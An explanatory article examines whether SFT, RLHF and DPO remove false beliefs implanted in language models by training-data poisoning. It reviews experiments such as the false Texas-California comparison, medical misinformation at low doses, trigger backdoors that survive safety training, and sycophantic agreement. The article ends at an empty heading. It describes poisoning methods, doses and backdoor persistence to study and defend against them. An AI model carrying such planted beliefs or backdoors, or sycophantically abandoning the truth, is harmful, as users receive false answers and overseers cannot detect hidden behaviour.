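# Can alignment training remove implanted false beliefs from language models, and does knowledge editing do better?

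## What it means for a model to hold an implanted false belief

A large language model is a program that generates text, and it acquires nearly all of its factual knowledge from its training documents. Some of those documents contain honest errors, and others contain falsehoods that someone wrote for a model to learn. Researchers call it poisoning when someone puts false or harmful material into a model's training data, whether on purpose or by neglect. A model holds an implanted false belief when it has learned a false claim through poisoning, or through a direct change to its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and now responds as if the claim were true across many differently worded prompts.

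Every commercial model goes through further training after learning from those documents, mainly to make it helpful and safe. If this training also removes false beliefs, developers need no separate repair. If it does not, they can train the model on the correct facts or rewrite the relevant weights directly. Choosing between these options requires knowing what the training consists of and deciding what would count as removing a belief.

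### How developers train a commercial model

Training starts with pre-training, in which developers feed the model trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), many of them from the web. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next token a little better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is hard to use because it tends to continue the user's text when the user wants an answer.

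Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. The model is still trained to predict text, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model generates several answers to a prompt, people mark which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty that keeps it close to an earlier version of itself. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams usually repeat this process, revising the preference data, the safety policies and the reward model as they go.

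Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison but needs no reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both against a reference model, normally the SFT model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual sequence as SFT followed by RLHF or DPO. Some developers use both RLHF and DPO. Many recent models then undergo further reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

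The best public record of the whole sequence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, a stage that teaches the model to handle long documents, and then SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, producing the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9, including repeated runs to find good settings. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order for a different open model. Commercial developers publish less, but the outline matches. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes pre-training on data that includes public web pages, then post-training and fine-tuning to make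 the model an assistant with particular values, with paid workers selecting preferred answers.

A model therefore usually encounters a false claim from the web during pretraining, among trillions of tokens. Later training is much shorter and mostly concerns how to respond to people.

### A false belief and three things that resemble it

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned a model so that it would treat California as larger than Texas. (Texas covers about 269,000 square miles and California about 164,000.) When asked whether Texas had the greater area, the finished chatbot answered no and gave matching areas of 121,500 square miles for Texas and 126,500 for California. The question contained no special phrase. Zhang and colleagues call the effect global because it can reach any user who asks about the topic.

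Unlike an implanted belief, a backdoor appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Suppose the poisoned documents had paired the false claim about Texas with a meaningless string of characters. The model would then answer correctly about Texas until someone typed that string, so an auditor who asks plain questions will miss the backdoor, though the same questions will reveal an implanted belief. In another attack that Zhang and colleagues tried, models poisoned to produce gibberish on a trigger were indistinguishable from clean models, on their measure of gibberish, when the trigger was absent. A backdoor also stays dormant throughout any later training that never includes its trigger, whereas a false belief about Texas could in principle come up in any conversation about geography. Evidence about whether backdoors survive safety training therefore does not automatically apply to beliefs.

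An implanted belief resembles a hallucination more closely. A model with only a weak grasp of the two areas may guess, and may on one occasion guess California. It may answer correctly when the question is repeated or reworded, because no training text pushed it towards that particular mistake. A model with an implanted belief keeps making the same mistake. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of false text in continued pre-training, distinguishes targeted misinformation from random noise in this way, because misinformation repeatedly reinforces one plausible wrong association, which next-token training may then amplify. The difference is one of degree, though, since a misconception repeated on thousands of websites can become implanted without any attacker.

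Finally, a model can state that California is larger while representing the claim internally as false. It may be playing a part because the prompt describes a fictional country, or its training may have rewarded the wrong answer without changing what it would otherwise rely on. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. The output can be identical to that of a model with a false belief, but there is no false belief to correct. Researchers need evidence of belief beyond the output to tell the two cases apart. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) points out that deception makes sense only relative to a belief.

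### Belief as a working term

Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. Most experimental work avoids the dispute by adopting a pragmatic view that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a system has a belief to the extent that an observer can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. A rival view also requires some internal structure that represents the proposition. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a related distinction between storing information and knowing it. A model's internal states may contain information that a researcher could extract, without being states of knowledge. This matters for correction because the true area of Texas could survive in this form inside a model that reasons and answers from the false one.

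Smolin and Wilder tested the pragmatic reading. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, some probabilities and some decisions. They then inferred one number per case, the model's degree of belief, from some of its responses and used that number to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation. Less capable models scored much lower.

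This supports using the word "belief" for strong models, but the support is indirect for the Texas example, because Smolin and Wilder studied judgements about cases described in the prompt, whereas a belief about Texas is retained from training. Much of the research on implanted beliefs also uses small models, whose behaviour is probably less well described by a single underlying belief. For those models, "the model believes" is shorthand for a pattern of behaviour that may be inconsistent.

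Researchers look for that pattern with four tests, each stricter than the one before:

- Direct answer: the model names California when a user asks, in various wordings, which of the two states is larger.
- Use in another task: the model relies on the false claim when a task depends on it without mentioning it, such as dividing a survey budget between the states by land area.
- Resistance to challenge: the model keeps to the claim when a user argues against it or asks the model to scrutinise its own answer.
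- Internal representation: a probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train on the network's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones, places "California is larger than Texas" among the true ones.

The direct-answer test is whether the model consistently outputs the claim, or something like it, when asked. This corresponds to a criterion from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, which *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts in its behavioural account of belief. The other three tests together measure what *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary pre-training.

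A model can favour a false claim when tested on it directly but make very little use of it in another task. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact. In direct comparisons of the true and false capitals, the models favoured the false one 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then built a game in which a fixed rule picks one of eight city cards based on the model's yes-or-no answers to seven questions. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with copies trained on true statements.

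Some of that gap comes from the game's rule, which corrects any single wrong answer, so the false card wins only when several answers point to it. But the gap also appears in the individual answers. When a single question separated the two capitals, the smallest model leaned towards the false one on 42.4 per cent of boards, compared with about 27 to 29 per cent for clean models. A model can therefore reproduce a false sentence almost every time and still make limited use of it.

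Resistance to challenge is hard to interpret because some models give in to users on any subject. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled after DPO. If such a model drops its claim about California under pressure, it may only be agreeing with the user. A fair experiment would also challenge some of the model's true beliefs and compare how often it abandons those with how often it abandons the implanted ones.

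Probes can mislead in either direction. A probe that separates implanted claims from ordinary truths may have picked up a quirk of the training documents, and Slocum and colleagues caution that such a difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claims. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence with the model's other beliefs, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing behaviour. It treats none of them as sufficient alone. A probe result is therefore most convincing when the behavioural tests agree with it.

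### Three remedies and what each requires

Ordinary alignment training is the SFT plus RLHF or DPO that developers do anyway, on general data about helpfulness and safety. That data contains nothing about the relative size of Texas and California, so any change to the false belief would be a side effect.

Targeted correction is further training on data that states the true fact in place of the false one. The developer has to know that the model is wrong about Texas, know the right answer, and write or generate text that teaches it.

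Knowledge editing changes chosen facts in a trained model, here by computing a direct change to the weights. In the version that Slocum and colleagues used, the engineer must reduce each fact to a single sentence with a subject, the object the model currently attaches to it and the object that should replace it. For example, the sentence could begin "The larger of Texas and California is", with "California" as the old ending and "Texas" as the new one. A false story with many connected parts therefore has to be inserted one fact at a time.

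Ordinary alignment training is the only method that doesn't need a list of false facts, which is the main reason to care whether it succeeds. Pre-training datasets are so large that, as Zhang and colleagues note, they are to some degree unverifiable. A developer who doesn't know that someone planted a claim about Texas cannot correct or edit it, and can only hope that general training removes it.

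### Gone, hidden or untouched

Any of these remedies may remove the belief. The model then names Texas, uses the right areas in other tasks, does not return to California under questioning, and represents the true statement as true. If the remedy leaves the belief untouched, asking the direct question is enough to reveal it.

In an intermediate case, the model hides the false belief behind a corrected answer. It names Texas when a user asks, but still divides the survey budget as though California were larger. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar split even before any correction. After training on 500 false statements for each fact, their smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 direct comparisons. Yet those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 game boards on which the model's pick moved from the true capital to the false one. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way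 on only about 3 boards. The correct answers had also become very fragile, with the model's margin in favour of the true capital shrinking from 18.4 to 0.15 on a logarithmic scale where zero means no preference. When Tian and Rizoiu then trained models on the true facts, the correct answers returned, but the decisions that depended on them did not recover.

Tian and Rizoiu observe that most earlier studies of false documents in training judged success by the model's answer to the altered question. On that measure, a model that has lost its false belief about Texas scores the same as one that has only learned to answer the question correctly.

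## What the training objectives predict

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to increase a measurable quantity called the objective. SFT has one objective, while RLHF and DPO share another. Both are simple enough that we can roughly predict what should happen to a false belief when the training data never mentions it.

### Supervised fine-tuning on unrelated conversations

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model with the false belief that California is larger than Texas, and one training example pairs a request for help with a cover letter, x, with a good reply, y. The algorithm first computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the rate at which the log-probability of the reply rises as that weight increases. It then multiplies each number by a small constant, the learning rate η, and adds the result to the corresponding weight.

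All of the model's answers depend on the same weights, so this step also affects what it says about Texas. Let q be the question of which state is larger and a be one possible answer. To a first approximation, the answer's log-probability changes by

Δ log p(a | q) ≈ η · ⟨∇ log p(a | q), ∇ log p(y | x)⟩

∇ denotes a gradient, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive if weight changes that make the cover letter more likely also make the answer a more likely, and negative if they make that answer less likely. It is close to zero if the two texts depend on different weights, or if the positive and negative products cancel out.

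*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives a more detailed version of this formula and illustrates it with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 made the network more confident about other 4s. It also raised the probability the network gave to the label 4 for images of 9s, which look similar. Predictions for images that looked very different barely changed. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) describes the influence of one example on another as depending on how similar their gradients are and how strong the update is. Examples with similar gradients need not be about what a person would consider the same topic.

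For a false belief, what matters is the balance between the two answers. Subtracting the formula for "California" from the formula for "Texas" gives the change in the log-odds of the true answer:

Δ log [p(Texas | q) / p(California | q)] ≈ η · ⟨∇ log p(Texas | q) − ∇ log p(California | q), ∇ log p(y | x)⟩

Much of what a chat example teaches cancels out in this difference. Training the model to reply in full sentences, for example, may raise the probability of "Texas is larger" and "California is larger" by the same amount, which leaves the belief unchanged. A conversation about a cover letter has nothing to do with which state is larger, so any remaining effect should be small and could either strengthen or weaken the false belief.

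Small effects can add up over a long training run, but they add up slowly when their directions vary. As an illustration, suppose a model gives the false answer 95 per cent of the time, and each unrelated example moves the log-odds by 0.001 in a random direction. After 100,000 examples, the log-odds would typically have moved by about 0.32, and the model would still give the false answer 93 to 96 per cent of the time. If every example instead moved the log-odds by 0.001 towards the true answer, Texas, as a text stating the fact would, about 2,900 examples would make the two answers equally likely.

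Real datasets are less random than this. A dataset with a consistent slant could push a fact steadily in one direction, not necessarily towards the truth. Ren and Sutherland suggest their analysis may explain a kind of hallucination that grows stronger after fine-tuning, in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another.

The formula is also exact only for a vanishingly small step, while a full SFT run takes thousands of steps, during which the gradients change. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, and some evidence supports this. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied 14 language tasks and found that fixed inner products often describe fine-tuning well when the task is framed as predicting a missing word. *Mining Useful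 General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that in larger models the inner products change during fine-tuning but their directional structure remains stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can keep fine-tuning close to the linear approximation by penalising movement away from the original weights. The argument is therefore a reasonable guide to short, gentle fine-tuning, but a weaker one when training changes the weights a lot.

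### Preference training and the odds of a true answer

RLHF scores the model's own answers, so in principle it can penalise a falsehood directly. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model (usually the SFT model). If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the model that best satisfies this objective is

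π∗(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref gives the reference model's probabilities, π∗ gives the probabilities at the optimum, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. DPO has the same optimum.

Dividing the formula for the true answer by the formula for the false one removes Z(x), because both answers belong to the same prompt:

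π∗(true | x) / π∗(false | x) = [π_ref(true | x) / π_ref(false | x)] · exp((r_true − r_false) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the true answer against the false one by a number that depends only on β and the gap between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues relate rewards to human choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which the same gap determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other. The table applies both formulas, with β at 0.1, to a model that gives "California" a probability of 95 per cent and "Texas" 5 per cent before training.

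| Reward gap (true minus false) | Raters who prefer the true answer | Factor applied to the odds | True answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 20.1 | 51% |
| −0.2 | 45% | 0.135 | 0.7% |

If true and false answers earn the same reward, the model keeps giving the false answer 95 per cent of the time. Raters may care about tone, length and politeness, and a polite answer scores the same on these whether it names California or Texas. The KL penalty then preserves the false belief just as it preserves true ones.

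Small majorities among raters have large effects. If 57 per cent of them prefer the true answer (a gap of 0.3), its probability rises from 5 per cent to about 50 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would take a majority of about 64 per cent. If 55 per cent prefer the familiar falsehood (a gap of −0.2), the probability of the true answer falls from 5 per cent to under 1 per cent. With β halved to 0.05, the gap of 0.3 raises that probability to about 95 per cent, and the gap of −0.2 cuts it to about 0.1 per cent.

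The model's starting probabilities matter just as much. If it had begun with a 99.9 per cent probability of giving the false answer, a gap of 0.3 with β at 0.1 would raise the probability of the true answer only to about 2 per cent. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training as selecting the desired behaviour from a model's wide knowledge and abilities. For example, they say a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. This presupposes that the model has also learned the truth, so preference training has very little to select if the model has learned only the misconception.

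### Where training departs from the optimum

The objective is an average over the training prompts, so if no prompt concerns the size of the two states, it does not constrain that answer. The answer may still change, because training on other prompts alters the weights it depends on. But the first-order argument for SFT applies here too, so there is no reason to expect the change to favour Texas.

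Including the question may not be enough either. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure in which developers sample two answers to each prompt from the reference model and ask people to choose between them. If the model falsely names California 95 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the pairs would contain two false answers. Raters would have to choose between those on other grounds, and DPO would then favour one statement of the falsehood over another. Only about one pair in ten would contain both the true answer and the false one.

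DPO can also make answers more likely when the developer did not intend it. Ren and Sutherland found that when training pushes down an answer that was already unlikely, most of the lost probability goes to the most likely other answer. They prove this "squeezing effect" for a simple classifier and report behaviour consistent with it in language models. Rejecting a rambling reply that the model would hardly ever have given could therefore strengthen "California". The same effect could help the true answer if raters reject "California" itself and the true answer is the model's next choice.

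Rewards also apply to whole responses, so training can reinforce a false statement because something else in the response earned the reward. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested this in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, using reinforcement learning on factual questions. Six open models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. About 25 to 55 per cent of the sentences in that reasoning contained a false claim.

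Atmakuru and Goyal collected false claims from responses that ended in a correct answer and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. On average, later versions of the models chose the false claim 4.83 percentage points more often than the version just before the relevant update. For false claims from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. In the experiment where models often retracted a claim before answering, the increase was about as large for retracted claims as for the others.

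The plausible distractors in these questions did not necessarily include the truth, so the result does not show that the models came to choose falsehoods over facts. Most of the runs also had no KL penalty, whereas the optimum above assumes one. Still, the experiment shows that a reward for correct answers can strengthen a false claim.

### Whether preferences track truth

The formula does not determine the size or sign of the reward gap. If people reliably prefer true answers, preference training should improve truthfulness in general, and perhaps weaken false beliefs that nobody has identified. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested the claim about general truthfulness on Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

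They trained each model on about 100,000 examples from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness dataset, in which every prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected reply. They first ran SFT on the preferred replies, then trained the resulting model separately with DPO and with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions probe common misconceptions, by asking the model to pick the correct answer from four or five options.

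Accuracy on truthfulness fell by an average of 25 per cent across the four models and both algorithms. This is probably a relative fall, since the chart's caption calls the decrease slight. Training on general preference data did improve moral judgement, which the dataset concentrates on. The share of immoral actions that the models failed to recognise as wrong fell from 56.8 per cent to 38.3 per cent after PPO and 40.3 per cent after DPO.

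Most of the fall in truthfulness came during SFT, before any reward was used, so the result is stronger evidence about imitating preferred replies than about the reward formula. Neither PPO nor DPO reversed the fall, though. On a separate test, the models also became much more likely to agree with stereotypes, and Li and colleagues suggest that the data had taught them to agree with users. The reward model in the PPO runs was imprecise even about preferences, matching people's rankings on only 69 per cent of held-out pairs.

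The models were small by current standards, and a single dataset cannot represent all preference data. Li and colleagues measured common misconceptions and did not implant any false beliefs. But TruthfulQA is a reasonable stand-in for beliefs that come from false text on the web, and the assumption that preference training favours truth failed on it for all four models.

### What post-training changes inside a model

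If ordinary alignment training mostly leaves factual knowledge unchanged, researchers should be able to see this in the network's internal activity. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base, SFT and fully post-trained versions of models from the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They gave a model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a false one that differed only in the city, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They then copied the internal activity from the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and one token at a time, and recorded where this shifted the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

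The resulting maps show where a model draws on its knowledge of the fact. In the Llama family, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on every dataset, including a set of facts that Du and colleagues took from the fine-tuning data itself. Copying activity from the base model into a post-trained one almost always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations of facts still function after post-training and that new ones develop alongside them.

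Du and colleagues also trained truth probes on each version. On the Llama models, a probe from the base model did almost as well on the post-trained versions as probes trained on those versions, and sometimes better, with differences of less than 4 percentage points across six datasets. By contrast, the base model's "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, transferred poorly. When they added it to the fully trained Llama model, the model refused harmless requests only 8 per cent of the time, whereas adding the model's own refusal direction made it refuse every one in their test. Post-training had substantially changed how the model refuses while leaving its separation of true from false nearly intact.

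This fits the prediction from the SFT formula, but it doesn't show that a false belief survives. The maps show where a model retrieves a fact, and they could look identical if the fact at that location had changed. Du and colleagues also studied the models' ordinary knowledge, not implanted beliefs. They cite a 2024 study by Lee and others that is more relevant to hidden beliefs. In that study, DPO reduced toxic output without removing the internal components that promote it, because the model learned to bypass them. A model could likewise retain a false belief while giving the corrected answer, although toxicity is a style of output and may not behave like a fact.

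A model can also abandon an answer it can still retrieve. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined how a user's mistaken opinion changes a model's answer. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small group of components registers the opinion several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and the opinion then biases the retrieval. Disabling those components removed most of the sycophancy and had little effect on accuracy. When the user gave no opinion and only asked "Are you sure?", a different group of components suppressed the model's original answer and promoted a revised one. Either process could make a model drop its claim about California when challenged, without changing the stored belief.

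Results on factual recall are more mixed. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, entered a competition in which models had to list every correct answer for a given subject and relation. Their base model scored 0.6836, while its instruction-tuned version scored 0.5681. They attribute the gap to changes in the weights, although the two models were also prompted differently, the base model through text completion and the tuned one through a chat interface. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that tuned models matched or beat their base models in every model family on a benchmark of statistical knowledge about the real world. Post-training evidently affects how well a model can produce what it knows, in a direction that depends on the task, but neither comparison shows whether any stored fact has changed.

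### What the theory leaves open

Both formulas need further measurements before they can give a number for an actual poisoned model. The SFT effect depends on inner products that vary with the model, the dataset and the wording of the claim. The RLHF effect depends on a reward gap that could be positive for the Texas claim, which many raters could check on a map, and negative for a technical claim that sounds right to most people. A researcher who has planted a claim can measure both quantities, but a developer who does not know which claim someone planted has no question q to put into either formula.

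Both formulas also describe the probability of a given answer to a specific prompt. Asking which state is larger and asking for a survey budget split between the states by land area are different prompts, each with its own gradient and reward gap. If raters see only the first, training could shift the model's answer to "Texas" while the model still gives California the larger share of the budget. Whether a correction carries over from one prompt to the other depends on how much the two rely on the same stored fact, and neither objective determines that.

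## Experiments that poison a model and then align it

Planting a false claim in a model lets researchers check whether the claim survives alignment training, because they know which question to ask. Zhang and colleagues ran the first direct test of this kind, which produced the chatbot with the false belief about Texas and California. Earlier experiments had added poison during fine-tuning or preference training, after the model had acquired most of its knowledge. Zhang and colleagues put the poison in the pre-training data and then aligned the models in the usual order.

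### Planting false comparisons during pre-training

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, with the public code for OLMo, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's open models. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, about 5 per cent of the original OLMo dataset. They placed poison at random positions in that text. It made up 0.1 per cent of the total, or 100 million tokens, a share they consider practical for a real attacker.

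For the belief attack, Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. The planted claim about a factual comparison was always false, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant. For products, they picked the favoured brand at random. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o then generated 50 differently worded questions for each pair, each with one answer that agreed with the planted claim and one that contradicted it. Forty of the questions for each pair went into the pre-training data with the planted answer, as short chats between a user and an assistant. The other ten were kept for testing.

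An even split of the budget would give each pair about a million tokens. The chats were a sentence or two long, so each probably appeared hundreds of times. A false claim on a handful of websites would get far less exposure.

Alignment after pre-training consisted of SFT and then DPO on the same two public datasets. These were OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations meant to teach helpfulness, and the preferred replies in Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data, with unsafe replies filtered out. Neither dataset was built to teach the heights of mountains or the weights of animals, so the alignment stage was not designed to correct the planted claims.

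### What remained after SFT and DPO

Zhang and colleagues scored each model by comparing the probabilities it gave to two prepared answers, such as "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" and the same sentence with the brands swapped. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the model gave the planted answer the higher probability. They then subtracted the success rate of a clean model of the same size, because a clean model sometimes favours the planted answer too.

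The poisoned models consistently favoured the planted answers about both products and facts, whether they had SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, so ordinary alignment training did not eliminate the false beliefs. Zhang and colleagues plot the increases in bias by model size on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points, and they found no pattern clearly explained by size. The surviving effect was limited, since even a rise of 25 points would mean that the poison had changed the outcome of only a quarter of the comparisons. A rise of about 50 points was possible, because a clean model should favour a randomly chosen brand about half the time.

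Zhang and colleagues did not score the poisoned models before alignment, so it is unknown how much alignment weakened the beliefs. They considered base models hard to score on attacks designed for conversation and give only sample outputs. In one, the 7-billion-parameter base model recommends HP over Epson for high-volume printing and offers plausible reasons. They count an effect as persistent if an aligned poisoned model differs measurably from an aligned clean one. The modest increases measured after alignment could mean that some beliefs never took hold, or that alignment partly erased them.

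Because the two answers are mirror images, neither gains an advantage in scoring from its length or style. But the method records only which answer is more probable. Raising the false answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent counts as a success for the attacker, while raising it from 1 to 40 per cent does not. The method also measures the probability of prewritten sentences, whereas users see what the chatbot generates. The aligned 7-billion-parameter model did generate the false answer about Texas, so at least one planted belief surfaced in conversation, but the study does not count how often this happened. The held-out questions reworded comparisons from the poisoned chats, so they test only direct answers. The study never required a model to use a planted claim in another task or defend it against a challenge.

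Several features of the set-up make it hard to extend the result to commercial models. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51 per cent on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63 per cent for the fully trained OLMo model of that size. A model that knows little about mountain heights has little to counteract false claims about them. Zhang and colleagues also wrote the poison as chats to make it more effective after post-training, whereas false claims on the web mostly appear in articles and posts. Their alignment stage did not include RLHF with a separate reward model, so raters had no chance to mark down the model's own false statements about the planted comparisons.

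The smallest share of poisoned data that can plant a lasting belief is also unknown. The backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived alignment even when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the belief attack below 0.1 per cent.

### Medical misinformation at a lower dose

Alber and others (2025) tested factual poison at 0.001 per cent in a *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation. One of the claims they explored came from an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, while performance on standard language benchmarks did not change. TechSpot also reports that the poisoned models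 matched clean ones on five medical benchmarks.

The team then tried to repair the models. According to TechSpot, neither prompt engineering (changing the instructions that accompany each question) nor instruction tuning (a form of SFT) reduced the effect of the poison. This agrees with the result for mountains and printers, and it concerns claims that could injure someone. But it is weaker evidence about belief, because adversarial prompts are designed to draw out bad answers. A rise in harmful completions need not mean that a model would repeat the same falsehood when a patient asks a plain question. If the instruction-tuning examples never mentioned the false medical claims, the SFT formula predicts this failure. If they included the correct facts, the failure is more serious, because it also counts against targeted correction.

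Filtering the model's output did work. Alber and others built an algorithm that picks out medical phrases in a model's answer and checks them against a knowledge graph, a structured database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Such a filter protects the reader but doesn't change the model, and it depends on a trustworthy database for the subject.

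### How firmly a belief sets before alignment begins

How strongly a model favours a false belief should partly determine whether later training can remove it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka tracked this preference during continued pre-training, which updates a finished model on new text. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on statements about 52 facts, such as the fastest animal or the atomic number of gold, and varied the share of statements that were false.

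When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the planted answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27 to 33 per cent of the time. With 90 or 100 per cent false statements, the rate exceeded 55 per cent at every model size and reached about 64 per cent in the largest model. The share of unclear answers stayed roughly constant throughout, so the poisoning mostly replaced correct answers with planted ones rather than just making the models less certain.

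A model's preferences tended to hold steady over many checkpoints (copies saved during training) and then switch within a short stretch. When all the statements were false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. That is roughly a million tokens at the batch size in the paper's appendix, although the main text gives a figure of about 100,000 tokens.

Some of this abruptness may come from the measure. As in the comparisons of printer brands, the outcome depends only on which answer is more probable, so a gradual change in the probabilities looks like a sudden flip when one answer overtakes the other. If poisoning has made the false answer only slightly more probable than the true one, a small accidental effect of alignment training might reverse the belief, but a wide gap would take a much larger effect to reverse.

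Churina and colleagues found support for this distinction by copying internal activity from a clean model into a poisoned one. This restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. The copying helped less when a model preferred the false answer more strongly, with a correlation of −0.74 in the 3-billion-parameter model.

The study did not include an alignment stage after the poisoning, so it cannot show whether SFT or DPO would have reversed any of these flips. A developer might see no reason to try, because in six of eight comparisons the poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA and on a test drawn from Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data did not differ significantly from the baseline. Performance on common-sense reasoning fell sharply, but a developer could attribute that to many causes.

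The poisoning was also unusually severe. Early in training, the models could fluently justify a planted answer, explaining for instance that helium has four protons. After 1,000 steps they still gave the planted answers, but their justifications had become repetitive and fragmented. Training only on variations of 52 facts can damage a model in ways that a few false pages among billions would not.

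### Behaviour that safety training opposes

Alignment training directly opposes harmful behaviour, but it did not directly oppose the beliefs about mountains and printers. Another attack by Zhang and colleagues seemed at first to show the effect of this difference. They poisoned models to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, and Zhang and colleagues initially concluded that safety training had overwritten the backdoor.

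The version published in 2025 withdrew that conclusion. Even before safety training, the models could not reliably write coherent answers to harmful requests, so the poison had not created a working backdoor for alignment to remove. The contrast with the surviving beliefs is therefore not evidence that alignment removes behaviours more easily than facts.

There is still good reason to expect such a contrast. The harmful requests in the poisoned documents came from the same Helpfulness and Harmlessness data that later supplied the safety training. If a model had learned to comply with them, SFT would train it on very similar requests followed by safe replies, and each example would make compliance less likely. By comparison, unrelated conversations would change the probability of a claim about Mount Everest only slightly and inconsistently.

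A trigger can protect a behaviour from alignment training, but a false belief has no trigger to protect it. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and others, 2024) found that safety training on clean data may fail to overwrite a backdoor that fine-tuning has successfully installed.

### Documents about Claude's own conduct

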